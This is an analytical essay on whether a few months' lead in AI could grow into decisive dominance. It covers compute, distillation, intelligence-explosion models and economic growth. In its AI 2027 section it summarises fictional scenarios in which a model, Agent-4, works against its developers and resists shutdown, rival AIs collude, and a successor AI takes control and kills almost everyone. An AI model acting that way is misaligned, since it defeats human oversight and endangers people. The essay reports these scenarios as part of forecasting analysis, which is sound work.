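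Copying the leader's inventions helps more, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. However, a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Leaders also gain from copying and hiring. They read what followers publish, and although some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, others move from poorer institutions to richer ones.

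Distillation is the method most likely to favour followers, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it makes training several times more efficient. If the gain were fourfold, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would in effect shrink to 2.5-fold.

Distilling a model, which means training a student model on its outputs, doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the results get worse as the student model gets smaller. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work, and developers still need large-scale training by trial and error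 to produce strong reasoning.

Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it doesn't rule this out. This supports the prediction that the lead will last, but not that it will grow. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the capability gap between the United States and China has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has too. It thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and could widen if American data centres outgrow Chinese ones or if AI speeds up the leaders' own research. After that, much depends on how many chips China can make, smuggle or rent.

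Compute explains the gap between American and Chinese developers better than it explains the ranking of the American ones. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five American developers for compute in early 2026, but first for model quality. All five had a lot of compute by Chinese standards, and talent and the ability to use AI in their own research may have mattered more than compute in separating them.

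A leader can also make distillation harder by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for two months. That denies rivals the outputs they would train on, but the company gives up sales that would help pay for its next chips.

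## Whether an intelligence explosion would make a small lead decisive

### From a small lead to a large gap

No AI developer has turned a lead of a few months into lasting control over its rivals. The argument that one could depends on AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that if AI went very quickly from human level to far beyond it, one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought this transition might plausibly take days or weeks, so a project with a one-month lead could complete it before any rival had begun.

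More recent versions of the argument allow for a slower transition. Once AI systems do the research, the developer with the best systems improves them fastest. The improved systems speed up its research further, so the capability gap widens until the leader can overpower its rivals economically or militarily. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a strong form of this view, in which any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time".

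Simple arithmetic shows when the gap would grow. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, $L$ months later. If the leader's capability at time $t$ is $F(t)$, the follower's is $F(t-L)$, and the gap between them is

$$F(t) - F(t-L) \approx L \times \text{current rate of progress}$$

The approximation is good when the rate has been steady for at least $L$ months. Suppose the lag is three months and capability is measured in months of progress at the old pace. The leader's progress suddenly becomes ten times faster, and the follower's does the same three months later, when it reaches the level where the leader sped up.

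| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 43 | 13 | 30 | 3 |

If the leader's progress speeds up tenfold, the gap grows from three months of progress at the old pace to thirty, even though the follower still reaches each level three months later. Thirty months is about the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the follower would be a generation of models behind. But the gap stops growing once the follower speeds up too. It keeps growing only if progress continues to accelerate or the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same level.

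A gradual acceleration has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second. By the paper's equations, a follower three months behind on the same path would trail by about 4% of the scale at month three and by about half of it at the end. Gan assumed the 18 months, taking the figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, so the model illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it will be.

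### How much faster progress might become

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after a company fully automates its research. They assumed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, that each system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, and that the company's stock of chips stays the same.

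That is 900 times as much thinking, but progress would speed up much less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and get in each other's way when they work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling would take about 11 days.

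What happens next depends on whether better AI finds improvements faster than improvements get harder to find:

$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\,p(1/r - 1)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of times software doubles when the AI labour spent on improving it doubles, and $p$ reflects the diminishing returns to adding more researchers. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if $p$ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last when $r$ is 1.2, and 9% more when $r$ is 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's median for $r$ is 1.2, but their range is 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that $r$ falls as software approaches its limits.

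They conclude that the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing those three years into four months at about 40%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

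If AI developers made three years of progress in one year, a three-month lead would equal about nine months of progress at the ordinary pace. Chinese developers have often been about nine months behind, and that gap has not given any American company a decisive advantage, though it may matter more when the systems are superhuman. If the three years of progress took only four months, a three-month lead would equal 27 months of ordinary progress.

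Compute bottlenecks are the main reason to expect a smaller effect. Forethought's model assumes that more thinking can compensate considerably for a shortage of experiments, which may be wrong. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. On their view, the whole explosion might yield about a year of ordinary progress, and it could not put a follower further behind by more than that.

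There is some evidence that progress has already begun to speed up. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

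If progress in general capability had sped up sevenfold, a two-month lead would now equal 14 months of progress at the old pace. The ECI suggests a smaller speedup. Between June and November 2026, the best released model's score rose about twice as fast as the recent trend, and refitting the index may account for part of the rise. The loss figures cover one company and one kind of text, and they don't separate the contribution of AI researchers from that of larger training runs.

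The kind of explosion matters as well as its speed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one in which robots build the chip factories too. In the software version, the main delay in each cycle is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. Power would go to whoever owns the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States.

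An intelligence explosion that needed new chip designs would give some of the power to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which the chip supply chain depends on. One that needed new factories might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and permissive regulation. Each round of improvement would also take longer, because replacing the existing stock of chips takes about a year and building a factory takes several. A three-month lead would be a small part of each round, and rivals would have more time to respond.

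### What would change the lag itself

A real follower would not repeat the leader's path exactly. It could go faster by copying, or more slowly because it has fewer chips.

Gan shows how much depends on copying. In his model, diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the capability gap each month, while the follower's own research adds a fixed amount $a$. If the leader stops when the gap is $G_0$, the follower catches up after

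$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

As the follower catches up, it has less left to copy, so its progress slows. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, it would need 4.4 months. The lag is six months in both cases, so a leader can't work out from the lag alone how long it could pause before being caught. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the share of the follower's progress due to copying, 81% at the start, to match it.

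Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that it is a mistake to give up safety rules for a lead, because copying and cheaper training erode the lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power. Abiri also lists published research, leaks and researchers who change employers as ways knowledge reaches rivals.

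Abiri's figures are good evidence that leads have been hard to keep, but they overstate how far the gap closed. They measure differences in score, and Chinese models remained months behind on the ECI through the end of 2025. They also come from a period when humans did most of the research. Researchers who change jobs take less knowledge with them if AI systems inside the company make most of the discoveries. Abiri allows that a one-year lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

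Theft can shorten a lag more abruptly than ordinary copying. A follower that stole the leader's current model would catch up that day, but would fall behind again if it had fewer chips to run and improve the model.

A leader can also turn a temporary advantage into a more lasting one. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson suggests that a company that automated research first could attract investors with far better demonstrations and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. Buying the chips would lengthen the lag because followers would have less compute to repeat each step.

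The lead shrinks if the leader reaches a limit. Suppose existing chips allow only as much further software progress as human researchers would make in five to ten years. A leader working 100 times faster would make that progress in 18 to 37 days. A follower three months behind on the same path would reach the same limit three months later, closing the software gap. The lead would then be decisive only if the leader had used those three months to gain something its rivals could not copy.

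### The lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how such a race might go. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's acceleration with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster its algorithms improve with AI help than without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August. Algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress, and chips don't arrive any faster, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

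In the story, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, which helps DeepCent cut its lag from six months to two by August. DeepCent is then making algorithmic progress at 10 times the normal speed, as OpenBrain was two months earlier, so this part of the story fits the simple picture of a follower repeating the leader's path. Two months at 10 to 25 times the normal speed equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. American officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent defenceless in cyberwarfare.

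OpenBrain's other American rivals do worse. In July 2027 they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind. They can't copy OpenBrain's best systems because it has kept them private.

The story then splits over whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, a model its researchers suspect of working against them. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using it, and by November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, afraid that the United States could soon topple his government, offers large concessions for a treaty. The Americans refuse because they think they are winning.

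The three-month lead might have been enough to defeat China, but the company that holds it no longer controls its AI. Agent-4's successor pursues its own goals, and China's most advanced AI also has goals its makers did not intend. Both countries arm themselves until 2029, when the two AI systems arrange a peace that leaves a jointly designed successor in charge, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone.

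In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a more transparent model, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent, but the government has moved most of the other American companies' compute to OpenBrain, which now has half the world's supply and five times as much as DeepCent. China still fears that the Americans will build an insurmountable lead, because AI systems now do the research in both countries and clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

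The AI 2027 story moves faster than Forethought expects. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. The story's premise of one clear American leader also looks less likely than it did in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the ECI in late November 2026.

A later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from a closer race. At the start of 2027, two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain, and China is more than six months behind. OpenBrain pulls further ahead during the summer but loses its lead after its rivals merge, the government shuts down Agent-4, and most of OpenBrain's compute goes to the merged company. China, helped by a stolen copy of Agent-4, briefly takes the lead.

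Steven, the scenario's author, thinks a narrow race would make companies less willing to slow down for safety but quicker to release their models, so the public and the government would learn sooner what those models can do. More companies would also produce a greater variety of powerful AI systems, which would raise the chance that at least one is safe. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and optimistic, and suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything". Agent-4 also resists its shutdown in the second scenario, so the size of the lead isn't the only difference between the two, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of a closer race.

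### From better AI to domination

Even a large capability gap does not by itself give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was slightly worse. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. And a leader would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

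In his essay for Forethought, Davidson considers an economic route that would need no war. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the essay's simplest model, an economy that starts at size $Y_0$ has grown by time $t$ to

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the feedback. If one country starts out twice as large as another, it will be three times as large by the time its own economy has doubled. The smaller country follows the same curve at a constant distance in time, so this is another case in which the gap grows while the lag does not.

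Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, and if the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise the United States above half, and notes that it and its allies together already exceed that share. Cutting off trade would be costly at first, because no country makes everything it needs, but a fast-growing economy might recover quickly.

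Davidson finds diffusion a stronger objection. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. An American system might teach a German manufacturer to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. American companies would compete to sell such help, and the government would have to block many of the sales to keep the technology at home. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make that effort, by extending their controls on chip exports.

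A single company would have to grow much faster. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. If that capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He would bet against such rapid doubling right after AI becomes able to do all human work. He estimates about a year per doubling, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, he called the faster rate more plausible after a software explosion.

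This example depends heavily on the length of the company's lead. With a lead of three months instead of nine, monthly doubling would produce only $8 trillion in capital, and the capital would have to double about every ten days to overtake the rest of the world. The company would also need the government to stay out, although the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

Nobody has established how large a lead would be decisive. Gan tries several lengths in a model of two equally capable countries that agree to pause AI development. Each might cheat if it expected to gain a decisive lead before the other found out. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can't work in Gan's example, because enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement can last about a year, and if it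 is 18 months, nearly two years. These results depend on illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs.

A country that takes the lead may also not keep it. In Gan's main example, the weaker country could secretly restart and overtake a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months. But the weaker country's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, and once it is ahead it has nothing left to copy. The original leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the weaker country would have to use its advantage before then.
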